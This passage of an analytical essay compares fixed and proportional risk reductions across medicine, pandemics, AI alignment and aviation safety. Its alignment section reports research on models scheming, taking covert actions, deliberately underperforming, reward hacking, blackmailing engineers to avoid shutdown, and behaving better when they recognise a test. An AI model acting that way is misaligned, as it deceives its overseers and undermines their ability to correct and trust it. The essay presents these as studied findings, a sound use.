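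For side effects, Sheps's advice favors the survival ratio, which is the proportion of people unharmed with treatment divided by the proportion unharmed without it. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite an Israeli study in which a COVID-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. Applying that ratio to a patient with a 1% baseline risk gives a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while applying the study's survival ratio, 0.999973, gives a risk barely above 1%. When a harmful outcome is rare, a constant survival ratio means that the treatment adds nearly the same number of percentage points to everyone's risk, which is why some doctors advise combining relative benefits with absolute harms.

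That advice matters for biosecurity work that carries risks of its own, such as research on dangerous pathogens. Suppose a programme removes 1% of the risk of extinction by disease, but laboratory accidents add 0.001 percentage points. The programme lowers the total risk only if the baseline risk is above 0.1%, so someone who puts the baseline at 2% should support it, while someone who puts it at 0.05% should oppose it.

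### The dispute over odds ratios

Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, argue that researchers should stop using risk ratios. They show that, for a fixed odds ratio, the risk ratio moves towards 1 (no effect) as the outcome becomes more common. With an odds ratio of 0.5, the risk ratio is about 0.50 at a baseline risk of 1%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.91 at 90%. They find the same pattern in 140,620 Cochrane trials after grouping them by odds ratio, and conclude that only the odds ratio measures a treatment's strength.

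In one of the paper's examples, a meta-analysis of hormone treatment for prostate cancer, the pooled odds ratio was 0.64 and the pooled risk ratio 0.75. The paper gives the number of patients doctors must treat to prevent one death, which is 1 divided by the risk difference, as 58 using the odds ratio and 80 using the risk ratio at a baseline risk of 10%. Those figures are actually for a baseline of 5%, and the correct ones for 10% are 30 and 40. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the choice of ratio changes the prediction by about a third at either baseline.

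Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, call the reasoning circular. Trials with the same odds ratio but different baseline risks must, mathematically, have different risk ratios, so grouping trials by odds ratio cannot show whether real treatments keep the odds ratio constant. *Is the Odds Ratio "portable" in meta-analysis?*, an earlier reply by some of the same researchers (Xiao, Chen and colleagues), checked 40,243 Cochrane meta-analyses and found that odds ratios tended to be higher where baseline risk was lower. For a protective drug, a higher odds ratio means a weaker effect. Some of this correlation may be spurious, because it was not corrected for chance variation in the untreated groups. The 2021 reply compared odds ratios and risk ratios with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses and concluded that which one varies less depends on the setting.

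Huitfeldt and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a shared mixture of people who respond to a treatment can keep the odds ratio constant across groups only if the groups' baselines are equal or the treatment does nothing. If the mixture fixed the odds ratio, pooling the groups would leave it unchanged, but pooling generally changes it. For example, suppose a treatment halves the odds in two equal-sized groups with baselines of 10% and 90%. The average risk falls from 50% to about 43.5%, an odds ratio of 0.77 rather than 0.5. Forethought's correction for an uncertain baseline comes from the same averaging.

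Another argument against the risk ratio is that the baseline limits its possible values, but this limit applies only to treatments that raise risk. *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) points out that at a baseline of 50%, the risk ratio cannot exceed 2, while the odds ratio can take any value. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) still cites this limit as a reason why a common odds ratio can hold across widely varying baselines and a common risk ratio cannot. A risk ratio between 0 and 1 is possible at every baseline, so the objection does not apply to proportional cuts in risk.

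For existential risk the dispute matters mainly to people who think catastrophe is likely, since the two rules nearly agree at low baselines.

### Bed nets and the deaths they prevent

A proportional reduction can be measured well in one setting and still not hold in another, and insecticide-treated nets are an example. The Cochrane review *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria* (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018) pooled large African trials and found that nets cut deaths from all causes among young children by 17%. That is about 5.6 fewer deaths a year for every 1,000 children protected, which implies that roughly 33 in 1,000 would have died each year without nets.

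In a country where only 10 in 1,000 young children die each year, the trials' fixed cut would mean that nets prevent 5.6 deaths per 1,000 children, more than half of the total. The proportional cut would mean 1.7. Both figures are probably too high if malaria is less common there, because nets prevent deaths from malaria and not from other causes. If nets prevent half of malaria deaths everywhere, a 17% fall in all deaths means that malaria caused about a third of deaths in the trial areas. If malaria causes only one death in twenty in the new country, nets would prevent 0.25 deaths per 1,000 children there, about a seventh of what the proportional cut predicts.

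The share of malaria that nets prevent also depends on transmission. An earlier edition of the review, Lengeler (2004), reported that nets cut episodes of malaria by 50% in areas of stable transmission, where people catch it year after year, and by 62% where transmission was unstable. Part of the explanation may be that children in the worst areas receive so many infectious bites that blocking half of them still leaves enough to make them ill. This difference is small compared with the variation in how many deaths malaria causes, so it would be fair to approximate the effect of nets as a proportional cut in malaria risk, though not in all deaths.

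### Epidemics and the threshold

Most of these trials measure a patient's own risk. A pandemic also depends on R, the average number of people that each case infects, which has a threshold at 1. If R is below 1, every chain of infection eventually dies out. If R is above 1, a chain may die out by luck while it is small, or it may grow into a large outbreak.

A simple branching model gives the chance of each. Suppose each case infects others at a steady rate until it recovers, after a random length of time. Let q be the chance that a chain starting from one case dies out. Either the case recovers before infecting anyone, with probability 1/(1 + R), or it infects someone first, with probability R/(1 + R). After an infection there are two cases, and both of their chains must die out, which has probability q². So

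q = 1/(1 + R) + R/(1 + R) × q².

When R is above 1, the relevant solution is q = 1/R, so the chance that one introduction starts a large outbreak is 1 − 1/R. The table shows the effect of cutting transmission by a quarter.

| R before | R after | Chance of a large outbreak | Points removed | Share removed | Chance of dying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 75% to 67% | 8 | 11% | 25% to 33% |
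| 2 | 1.5 | 50% to 33% | 17 | 33% | 50% to 67% |
| 1.3 | 0.975 | 23% to 0 | 23 | 100% | 77% to 100% |

The measure removes more percentage points of risk, and a far larger share of it, where the baseline risk is lower, so its effect is neither a fixed amount nor a fixed proportion. It multiplies the chance that the virus dies out by four-thirds at every baseline, until that chance reaches 100%. In medical terms, the survival ratio is constant, so Sheps's advice to count the dead when a measure helps would mislead here. Someone who thinks the next pandemic virus will have an R of 4 should expect half as many percentage points of reduction from the measure as someone who thinks R will be 2.

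Successive measures also become more effective. If R starts at 4 and each measure cuts it by a quarter, the first removes 8 percentage points of risk, the second 11, the third 15 and the fourth 20. The fifth pushes R below 1 and removes the last 21, so a sixth would add nothing. Sittler and Muñoz Morán defended the proportional cut on the grounds that the last points of risk should be the hardest to remove. In this model they are the easiest, provided that the earlier measures are in place.

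More introductions make the threshold sharper. If a virus enters the population ten times, the chance that at least one introduction takes off is above 99.9% at an R of 4 and about 93% at an R of 1.3. Cutting transmission by a quarter leaves the risk above 99.9% if R starts at 4 and eliminates it if R starts at 1.3.

The pattern changes again if a few people cause most infections. Suppose infectiousness varies so much that roughly seven in ten cases infect nobody, which corresponds to a dispersion parameter of 0.1 in the standard formula for superspreading. One introduction then has about a 20% chance of starting a large outbreak at an R of 4, 11% at 2 and 4.5% at 1.3. Cutting transmission by a quarter lowers these chances by 3.4, 4.2 and 4.5 percentage points, respectively. That is close to a fixed cut, although large outbreaks still require an R above 1.

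### Vaccines, air, early warning and screening

Vaccines protect the people who receive them, and this protection is roughly proportional as long as the virus does not change. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite the trial in which a COVID-19 vaccine prevented 95% of cases of the original strain. A vaccine that also blocks transmission lowers R for everybody else. If it blocks 95% of transmission by recipients, and 60% of people receive it before the virus arrives, transmission falls by 57%, which is enough to stop a virus with an R of 2. At an R of 4, the same campaign lowers the chance of a large outbreak from one introduction from 75% to 42%, and stopping the virus would take about 79% coverage. A vaccine developed after an outbreak begins cannot lower the chance of that outbreak, but it can still reduce deaths.

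Cleaner indoor air reduces transmission, but only in the buildings that have it. If 60% of infections happen in such buildings and the cleaner air prevents half of those, transmission falls by 30%. There is little direct evidence on the size of the effect. In a randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes (Shoubridge et al., *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025), residents had about 9% fewer respiratory infections with the lamps, but the margin of error included no effect. A 9% cut in transmission everywhere would lower the chance of a large outbreak from 50% to 45% at an R of 2, and would stop an outbreak on its own only if R were already below 1.1.

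Earlier detection gives more time to respond, but it helps only if that time is enough. One monitoring system might raise the alarm when one person in 10,000 has caught a new virus, and another when one in a hundred has. At an unchanged rate of growth, a virus that doubles every seven days would reach everybody about 93 days after the first alarm or 47 days after the second. If an effective response takes 60 days to organise, only the early alarm comes in time. A virus that doubles every three days would take about 40 or 20 days, so neither alarm is early enough. A pessimist who expects a very fast virus should therefore see little value in detection unless the response also becomes faster, while an optimist who expects a slow one may find that the later alarm is early enough. Earlier detection helps most at intermediate growth rates, as with other problems that have a difficulty threshold.

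Screening DNA orders acts earlier than the other three measures. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer, to prevent someone from obtaining the material for a dangerous pathogen. This reduces the number of releases but does not change R. If releases are rare and screening stops a tenth of them, the risk from engineered diseases falls by about a tenth, whether the baseline is 0.02% or 2%. That cut is proportional, but it applies only to the risk from deliberate misuse, not to natural pandemics.

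If the total risk is low, a pessimist who expects ten times as many releases as an optimist should expect any of the four measures to reduce risk by about ten times as many percentage points. If they agree on the number of releases but the pessimist expects a more contagious virus, the pessimist should usually expect a cut in transmission to reduce risk by fewer percentage points than the optimist does.

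### One-off events and attackers who adapt

A trial counts outcomes in thousands of patients, so anyone can check what share of deaths a treatment prevents. Extinction can happen only once, so "a third of the risk" can only be an average over the kinds of pandemic that might occur. Suppose an analyst thinks R is equally likely to be 1.3, 2 or 4. Cutting transmission by a quarter then lowers the average chance of a large outbreak from 49% to 33%, or by about a third. But the intervention removes all of the risk if R is 1.3, a third if R is 2 and a ninth if R is 4. A colleague who is sure that R would be 4 has a baseline about 50% higher than the analyst's and should expect a cut of a ninth. Applying the analyst's one-third cut to the colleague's baseline would overstate the reduction threefold.

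Trials also do not test the steps between a terrible pandemic and extinction. A vaccine that prevents 95% of ordinary cases may still fail in most scenarios that end in extinction, because those are the ones in which defences failed. Trials therefore cannot show what share of extinction risk an intervention would remove, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie had to assume.

Deliberate attacks also violate the condition that makes a constant share plausible. In the penicillin example, the susceptible strains had to be as common among patients heading for rheumatic fever as among the rest. Such a condition holds only roughly for natural infections, since bacteria evolve resistance to widely used drugs. An attacker who knows about a defence has a reason to evade it. The attackers most able to do so are probably also the most likely to succeed, so the defence prevents the smallest share of the most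 dangerous attacks.

Persistent attackers, like any repeated danger, also reduce the share of risk that an intervention removes. Suppose a group would make five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success. Screening that halves the chance for each attempt lowers the group's chance of succeeding at least once from 97% to 76%.

Attackers can adapt to some of the four measures more easily than others. Filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or inactivate many kinds of airborne germ, so they depend less on predicting which one will appear. A vaccine usually protects against particular strains, and screening tries to stop the attacker directly. The main uncertainty for cleaner air is R, while for vaccines and screening it is how much attackers adapt.

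An intervention can cut risk by the same fixed amount for an optimist and a pessimist if the pessimist's baseline is higher because they expect more capable attackers. Suppose an optimist puts the risk of extinction by engineered disease at 0.2% and expects screening and vaccines to remove a fifth of it. A pessimist puts the risk at 2%, because of a few highly skilled groups, and expects the same defences to remove only a fiftieth. Both expect a cut of 0.04 percentage points. If the pessimist instead expects ten times as many attackers as the optimist does, all of the same skill, the defences still remove a fifth of the risk, or 0.4 points. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how fast the share of risk removed falls as attackers become more capable.

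## Alignment research: evidence from tests on AI systems

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. By Ord's estimates, it addresses the largest single existential risk. Researchers can measure part of its effect by counting how often a system misbehaves in test situations before and after training. As with the blood-pressure drugs, they can tell a fixed cut from a proportional one only by applying the same training to systems that start with different rates of misbehavior.

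### Training two models not to scheme

An AI system schemes if it secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to train two models not to scheme. They trained the models to reason about a written set of principles against scheming before acting. As a proxy for scheming, they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed widely from the training and covered more than 180 situations.

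| Model | Covert actions before | After | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 12.6 | 97% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 | 97% |

The proportional rule fits these two pairs far better than the fixed-amount rule. The training removed 8.4 percentage points from o4-mini. Removing the same number of points from o3 would have left it at 4.6%, whereas removing the same share would have left it at 0.45%, very close to the real figure. Applying o4-mini's change in log-odds to o3 gives almost the same result, 0.47%.

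This is weak support, however. The two starting rates differ by a factor of only 1.5, and the training nearly eliminated both. Any training that brings every model down to about a third of a percent will look proportional, even if the final rate doesn't depend on the starting rate. Telling those two possibilities apart would require very precise final rates. At 0.4%, five hundred runs produce two failures on average, so random variation would obscure most of the difference.

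### Ten failures and many methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the system is processing). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent proposed training methods, trained the small model for about half an hour with each one, and submitted the result for scoring on three to five benchmarks (standard public tests). The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and tested the best ones on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

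Their score is the share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score that training closes. A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap and cut its failure rate from 60% to 30%. The share of the gap closed therefore equals the proportional cut f. This follows from the choice of scale and is not evidence that training works proportionally.

Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude and supported the work, reports that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored). This spread isn't evidence against the proportional rule, because each failure had its own method and the models differed. The share of the gap closed also depends on who does the research. Anthropic reports that, on deception, six experienced human researchers proposed methods that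 closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents averaged 85% over several runs. The humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, and the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

The researchers included a benchmark only if the model's starting score was between 0.05 and 0.9, so every starting failure rate was between 10% and 95%. The results therefore give no direct evidence about failures that happen once in a thousand uses. For each failure, the researchers also picked the model with the most room to improve. This can exaggerate the gain, because a model's starting score may be low partly by chance. With about 200 examples per benchmark, this bias is probably small.

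### One training run on ten behaviours

A larger experiment by Chen and colleagues is a better test, because a single training run acted on ten harmful behaviours. Twelve agents worked for a week on a larger open model, GLM-4-32B. An AI auditor held 548 adversarial conversations with each trained version, and an AI judge scored its behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

The best acceptable version closed 53.7% of the gap to a perfect score of 1 for sexual content, but only 9.4% for harmful uplift, which means helping users do dangerous things. A proportional cut would have closed the same share of both gaps. A fixed cut would have lowered both scores by the same number of points, but the score for sexual content fell by 2.6 points, from 5.9 to 3.3, while the score for harmful uplift could have fallen by at most 0.85, even from the worst possible score of 10. A worse starting score also did not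 guarantee a larger drop, since misinformation started higher than sexual content, at 7.0, and fell by only 0.7.

The same study contains four pairs of average audit scores from different models and methods.

| Audit | Start | End | Points removed | Share of distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, Gemma-2-2B | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 28% |
| Prompt injection, Qwen3.5-2B | 8.7 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 86% |
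| Ten behaviours, GLM-4-32B | 6.20 | 4.92 | 1.28 | 25% |
| Ten behaviours, Qwen2.5-72B | 6.54 | 4.30 | 2.24 | 40% |

These data are not enough to choose between the fixed and proportional rules. The fixed cut that best fits all four rows is 3.0 points, with a typical error of 2.1 points. The best proportional cut is 51%, with a typical error of 1.7 points. The proportional rule's small advantage comes entirely from the prompt injection row, and without it both rules have a typical error of 0.4 points. A judge's scores are also not probabilities, and a step from 8 to 7 may not mean the same as a step from 3 to 2.

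These results are more informative about the effect of further research. On GLM-4-32B, the combined share of the gap closed was 17% after one day, 18% after three and 22% after seven. If each day had removed the same share of the remaining failures as the first, the total after a week would have been 73%. On Qwen2.5-72B, the agents reached 39% by the third day and found nothing better in the remaining four. Returns diminished much faster than a constant daily share would imply, although Chen and colleagues warn that the final figure for GLM-4-32B is where the search stopped, not a proven limit.

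Much of the agents' difficulty was that making models safer also made them less useful. One version of GLM-4-32B closed 48% of the gap, more than twice as much as the best acceptable version, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The size of the cut therefore depends partly on how much usefulness a developer will give up.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, the job of aligning an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours with roughly 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full alignment training for the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

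### Blackmail tests and filtered data

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes later work to train this out. According to CalcSnippets, a website that summarised the work, one intervention lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when the researchers rewrote the training responses to include reasoning about values and ethics. The site also reports that training on a large set of documents based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

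The rules make clearly different predictions for the last two results, because these start far apart and the one that starts higher doesn't end near zero. If both interventions were equally strong, then based on the fall from 22% to 3%, a fixed cut would bring 65% down to 46%, a proportional cut to 9%, and an equal step in log-odds to 17%. The actual figure was 19%, closest to the log-odds prediction. But the two interventions used different training data, and the match could be a coincidence.

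Other experiments come closer to giving the same treatment to models with different starting points. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave positive examples of AI behaviour to models trained on data without any discussion of AI and to models trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models ended up slightly less misaligned. A fixed cut would preserve the initial gap between the two kinds of model and a proportional cut would shrink it, so a small final gap favours the proportional rule only if the initial gap was large. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also varies the dose. It puts three base models through the same training pipeline with between 1 million and 1 billion tokens (pieces of words) of alignment material, which can separate the effect of the dose from that of the starting point.

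### From a failure rate to a catastrophe

Even a perfect measurement of failure rates in tests would leave the chance of catastrophe uncertain, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that their models' written reasoning often mentioned being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. They concluded that the awareness might explain part of the fall in covert actions they had measured after training. As an extreme case, suppose the training had taught o3 only to behave well when it recognised a test. If it recognised 97% of the tests, its measured rate of covert actions would have fallen from 13% to 0.4%, with no change in ordinary use.

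For the two larger open models, Chen and colleagues rejected any trained version that showed more awareness of being tested than the untrained version. Both models showed almost no such awareness before training. But the judge could detect awareness only from the conversation, so a model that recognised the test without mentioning it would pass this check.

A fix may also work only on the test it was made for. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model on a single prompt injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap. On three other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap, widened the gap by 12%, and closed 69% on one that involves an AI agent using tools. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test cut the model's blackmail rate but did not improve its results on a separate alignment assessment.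 Training on documents about the model's principles and stories about admirable AIs did improve its behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the training material.

The measured share can shrink even between two good tests of the same failure. The agents' best methods closed 82% of the benchmark gap for deception and 79% for prompt injection. In the audits, the methods selected for testing closed 28% of the gap for deception and 86% for prompt injection. An analyst who inferred a proportional cut of about 80% from the benchmarks and applied it to deception in general would have overstated the effect almost threefold by the audits' measure.

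Fixing known failures doesn't prevent new ones. CalcSnippets reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored perfectly on the evaluation that includes the blackmail tests. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes four further failures in leading models from across the industry, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

The gains may not carry over to more capable systems. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but all of these models were far smaller than the leading systems. The researchers also did not test whether the gains last through long further training on other tasks. Some dangerous failures may also be too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

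Finally, a system gets many opportunities to fail, and one failure may be enough. The table shows how the fall in o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% would change the risk of catastrophe if o3 had several independent opportunities to act covertly and a single covert action were enough to cause one.

| Opportunities | Chance of at least one failure before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
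| 1 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 10 | 75% | 3.9% | 95% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

The cut in the failure rate is the same in every row, but the cut in the chance of catastrophe ranges from 97% to 2%. Most covert actions are harmless. If only one in a million were catastrophic, a million opportunities would carry a risk of about 12% before the training and 0.4% after it, so the proportional cut in risk would be nearly as large as the cut in the failure rate.

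### Solved in time or not

Some researchers treat alignment as a problem with a difficulty threshold, which people will either solve or fail to solve before very powerful systems arrive. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early example, describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, and people must not build or deploy very advanced systems. Anthropic expected safety research to have the most effect in the intermediate scenario and thought it "unlikely to move the needle much on AI risk" in the pessimistic one.

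Suppose the three levels of difficulty are equally likely. Catastrophe never happens at the easy level, always happens at the hard level, and happens at the middle level unless research finds a solution. The baseline risk is then 67%. Research certain to succeed at the middle level would halve the risk to 33%, a cut of 33 points. Research with a 10% chance of finding the solution would cut the risk by 3.3 points, to 63%. That cut is a tenth of the risk that research can affect and a twentieth of the total risk.

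The same programme removes different amounts for people who spread their beliefs differently over the three levels.

| Belief in easy, middle and hard | Risk before | Risk after | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10%, 0% | 10% | 9% | 1 | 10% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 40% | 37% | 3 | 7.5% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 90% | 87% | 3 | 3.3% |
| 0%, 10%, 90% | 100% | 99% | 1 | 1% |

The points removed equal a tenth of the probability given to the middle level, whatever the baseline. People who disagree only about whether the problem is easy or hard should therefore expect the same fixed cut, as in the two middle rows. The cut is proportional only if the hard level has no probability or its probability rises in proportion to that of the middle level. As belief moves from easy to middle to hard, the points removed rise and then fall.

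On this view, a result such as the fall from 13% to 0.4% matters mostly as evidence about the level of difficulty, and it may be weak evidence. *Core views* warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. Suppose tests on today's models are certain to go well at the easy level, 90% likely to at the middle level and 80% likely to at the hard level. Someone who thought all three levels equally likely and then sees good results should lower the probability of the hard level only from 33% to 30%. The probability of the middle level stays at 33%, so the programme is still worth 3.3 points.

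Anthropic sees the recent results as early signs that automated alignment training could become practical soon, which suggests more confidence in the easier scenarios. Others doubt that success on measurable failures is much evidence about the hard part of alignment. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog essay prompted partly by alignment researcher Jan Leike's optimism, argues that early successes may leave little margin if the methods suddenly fail, and that human-level AI researchers might not help enough with aligning much more capable systems.

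*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to fail that the three levels leave out. Alignment research involves many tasks that people can't easily check, so AI agents doing it could produce convincing work with serious errors that nobody notices. Developers would then go ahead, wrongly believing the system was safe. If researchers had found no solution, they would have known it and could have decided against building the next system. Research of this kind could therefore raise the risk at the hard level, if developers would otherwise have held back.

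Research can also help at the hard level by showing that the problem is hard. In the example with equal beliefs, a programme with a 20% chance of producing evidence strong enough to stop dangerous systems from being built would remove 6.7 points of risk at the hard level, twice as much as it would remove through its chance of solving the middle level. How likely governments and companies are to act on such evidence is a governance question.

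### What this implies for optimists and pessimists

Whether a pessimist should expect a larger cut than an optimist depends on why the pessimist's baseline is high. Suppose an optimist puts the risk from AI at 2%, all of it from problems that more research could solve, and a research programme has a 10% chance of solving them. The optimist should expect the programme to cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points. A pessimist at 20% who thinks the problems are solvable but less likely to be solved in time should expect a cut of 2 points. A pessimist who agrees about the 2% but adds another 18% for the possibility that no method will work should expect a cut of only 0.2 points.

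Tests on current systems can't settle which pessimist is right. They do show that the share of risk removed for one failure shouldn't be applied to another, and that a share measured on today's models can't be taken as the share of catastrophic risk that the same research removes. The proportional rule is a reasonable default for someone who worries that too little work will happen in time. For someone who doubts that any amount of work would be enough, the rule overestimates the benefit, and the error grows with the baseline risk. At a baseline of 90%, the rule implies that the programme cuts risk by 9 percentage points, while someone who thinks the problem is mostly hard should expect a cut of 3, as in the table above.

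## Governance: evidence from accident records, treaties and regulation

Research can show that a system is dangerous, but stopping people from building or using it takes governance, which includes law, standards, treaties and coordination between states or companies. The effects of governance are hard to measure because nobody assigns rules to countries at random, the way researchers assign drugs to patients in trials. The best evidence comes from aviation, which has had enough accidents to count.

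### Fifty years of safer flying

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight would die on the journey. The last three columns below are derived from the results of their 2024 paper, as reported in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Boardings per death | Deaths per 10 million boardings | Deaths removed since previous period | Share removed |
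|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | 28.6 | | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 13.3 | 15.2 | 53% |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 7.7 | 5.6 | 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 3.7 | 4.0 | 52% |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 1.3 | 2.4 | 66% |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 0.7 | 0.5 | 42% |

A fixed cut cannot describe this record, because a second cut as large as the first would have taken the death rate below zero. A constant proportional cut fits much better. The rate fell by about 7% a year overall, varying between roughly 5% and 10% from decade to decade. The last period is only five years long, so its 42% fall works out at about 10% a year. Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024) quotes the paper's remark that "the annual percentage rate of decline did not fall" even as accidents became rarer.

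More recent figures are less clear. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) gives one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall of about 5% a year. But IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, puts the average fatality risk at 0.12 per million flights over both the last five years and the last ten. A steady 7% annual fall would have made the ten-year average about 0.15. The yearly figure also varies widely, rising from 0.03 in 2023 to 0.17 in 2025, when two crashes accounted for over 77% of deaths on board, according to IATA. There are too few crashes to tell yet whether the decline has slowed.

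Airline deaths per boarding fell by different proportions in groups of countries that started with different risks. *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever* (MIT News) describes earlier work by Barnett that found one death per 33.1 million boardings in the safest countries during 2008–2017, one per 7.4 million in a middle group and one per 1.2 million in the rest. In 2018–2022, the safest and middle groups both had about one death per 80 million boardings, and the rest had 36.5 times the safest group's rate, or about one per 2.2 million. The death rate therefore fell by about 59% in the safest group, 91% in the middle group and 45% in the most dangerous group.

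Chance could explain much of the difference. The two safer groups had only 153 passenger deaths between them in 2018–2022, 123 of them in one crash in China. The lists of countries also changed somewhat between the studies.

Even if a death rate fell by the same share every decade, that would not show that any single safety measure cuts risk by a constant share. Suppose five separate causes kill 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 passengers per 10 million, and each decade regulators eliminate the deadliest one that remains. The total falls from 16 to 8, then 4, 2 and 1, halving every decade. The halving comes from the order in which regulators eliminate the causes, since each measure would have removed the same number of deaths however dangerous the other causes were.

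Barnett credits several causes, including collision avoidance systems, training and the work of American regulators and accident investigators. He did not try to separate their effects, and his earlier paper did not explain what caused the trend. Safety efforts may also have grown, so the record does not measure how much an extra dollar reduced risk when risk was high compared with when it was low.

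Aviation also differs from existential risk because investigators can learn from each crash. Nobody could investigate an extinction, so industries that could cause one must learn from near misses. Barnett measures deaths per boarding rather than total deaths, so if boardings double while the rate halves, just as many people die. Likewise, halving the failure rate of AI systems would leave the total danger unchanged if people used them twice as much.

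### Layers of protection and what defeats them all

Engineers in hazardous industries can estimate the effect of a safeguard before any accident happens. They multiply the rate at which something goes wrong by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years. Operators miss the alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shutdown and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the tank bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once in a million years.

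Adding an independent safeguard that fails one time in ten would cut the accident rate by 90%, whatever the rate was before. A rule that requires such a safeguard therefore has a proportional effect, for the same reason that work on one of several necessary steps does.

Real safeguards often share a weakness. In 2011 the tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant knocked out nearly all the backup power at once, a common-cause failure, and three reactors melted down. The next table assumes that each backup generator fails one time in a hundred, and that one failure in twenty comes from a cause that disables every generator together.

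| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |

The second generator cuts the risk by 94%, the third by 15% and the fourth by almost nothing. The shared cause keeps the risk from falling below one in 2,000, and only a different kind of safeguard, such as a generator on higher ground, could lower that limit. An analyst who assumed independence would think three generators were 500 times safer than they are.

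Suppose a pessimist's estimate of the baseline risk is higher than an optimist's only because the pessimist thinks a single flaw is more likely to defeat every safeguard. Adding a safeguard then lowers both estimates by the same number of percentage points, since it wouldn't help against such a flaw. The same is true of alignment research when the extra risk comes from the possibility that no method will work.

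A 2007 laboratory leak illustrates how a danger can bypass good safeguards. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, recount that foot-and-mouth virus, which only laboratories at the highest level of biosecurity may study, escaped from a British facility through a badly maintained pipe. The authorities renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, but the virus leaked again two weeks later.

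### Standards that set a ceiling

A regulator can also cap the risk each operator may pose. If the cap is c, an operator whose risk r is above c must reduce it by r − c, and an operator below c need not change anything. The reduction is neither a fixed amount nor a fixed proportion of r, and it is largest where the risk was highest.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a benchmark of this sort for reactors, under which severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The benchmark guides the agency's decisions but is not a legal limit for each plant. If it were, a plant with a yearly risk of one in 5,000 would have to halve it, removing one accident per 10,000 years. A plant at one in 1,000, with five times the risk, would have to remove nine accidents over the same period.

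A ceiling on risk can reduce the total more than a larger effort spread evenly. If nine reactors each have a risk of one in 50,000 and a tenth has a risk of one in 1,000, halving the risk at all ten would halve the total. Bringing only the tenth down to a ceiling of one in 10,000 would cut the total by 76%.

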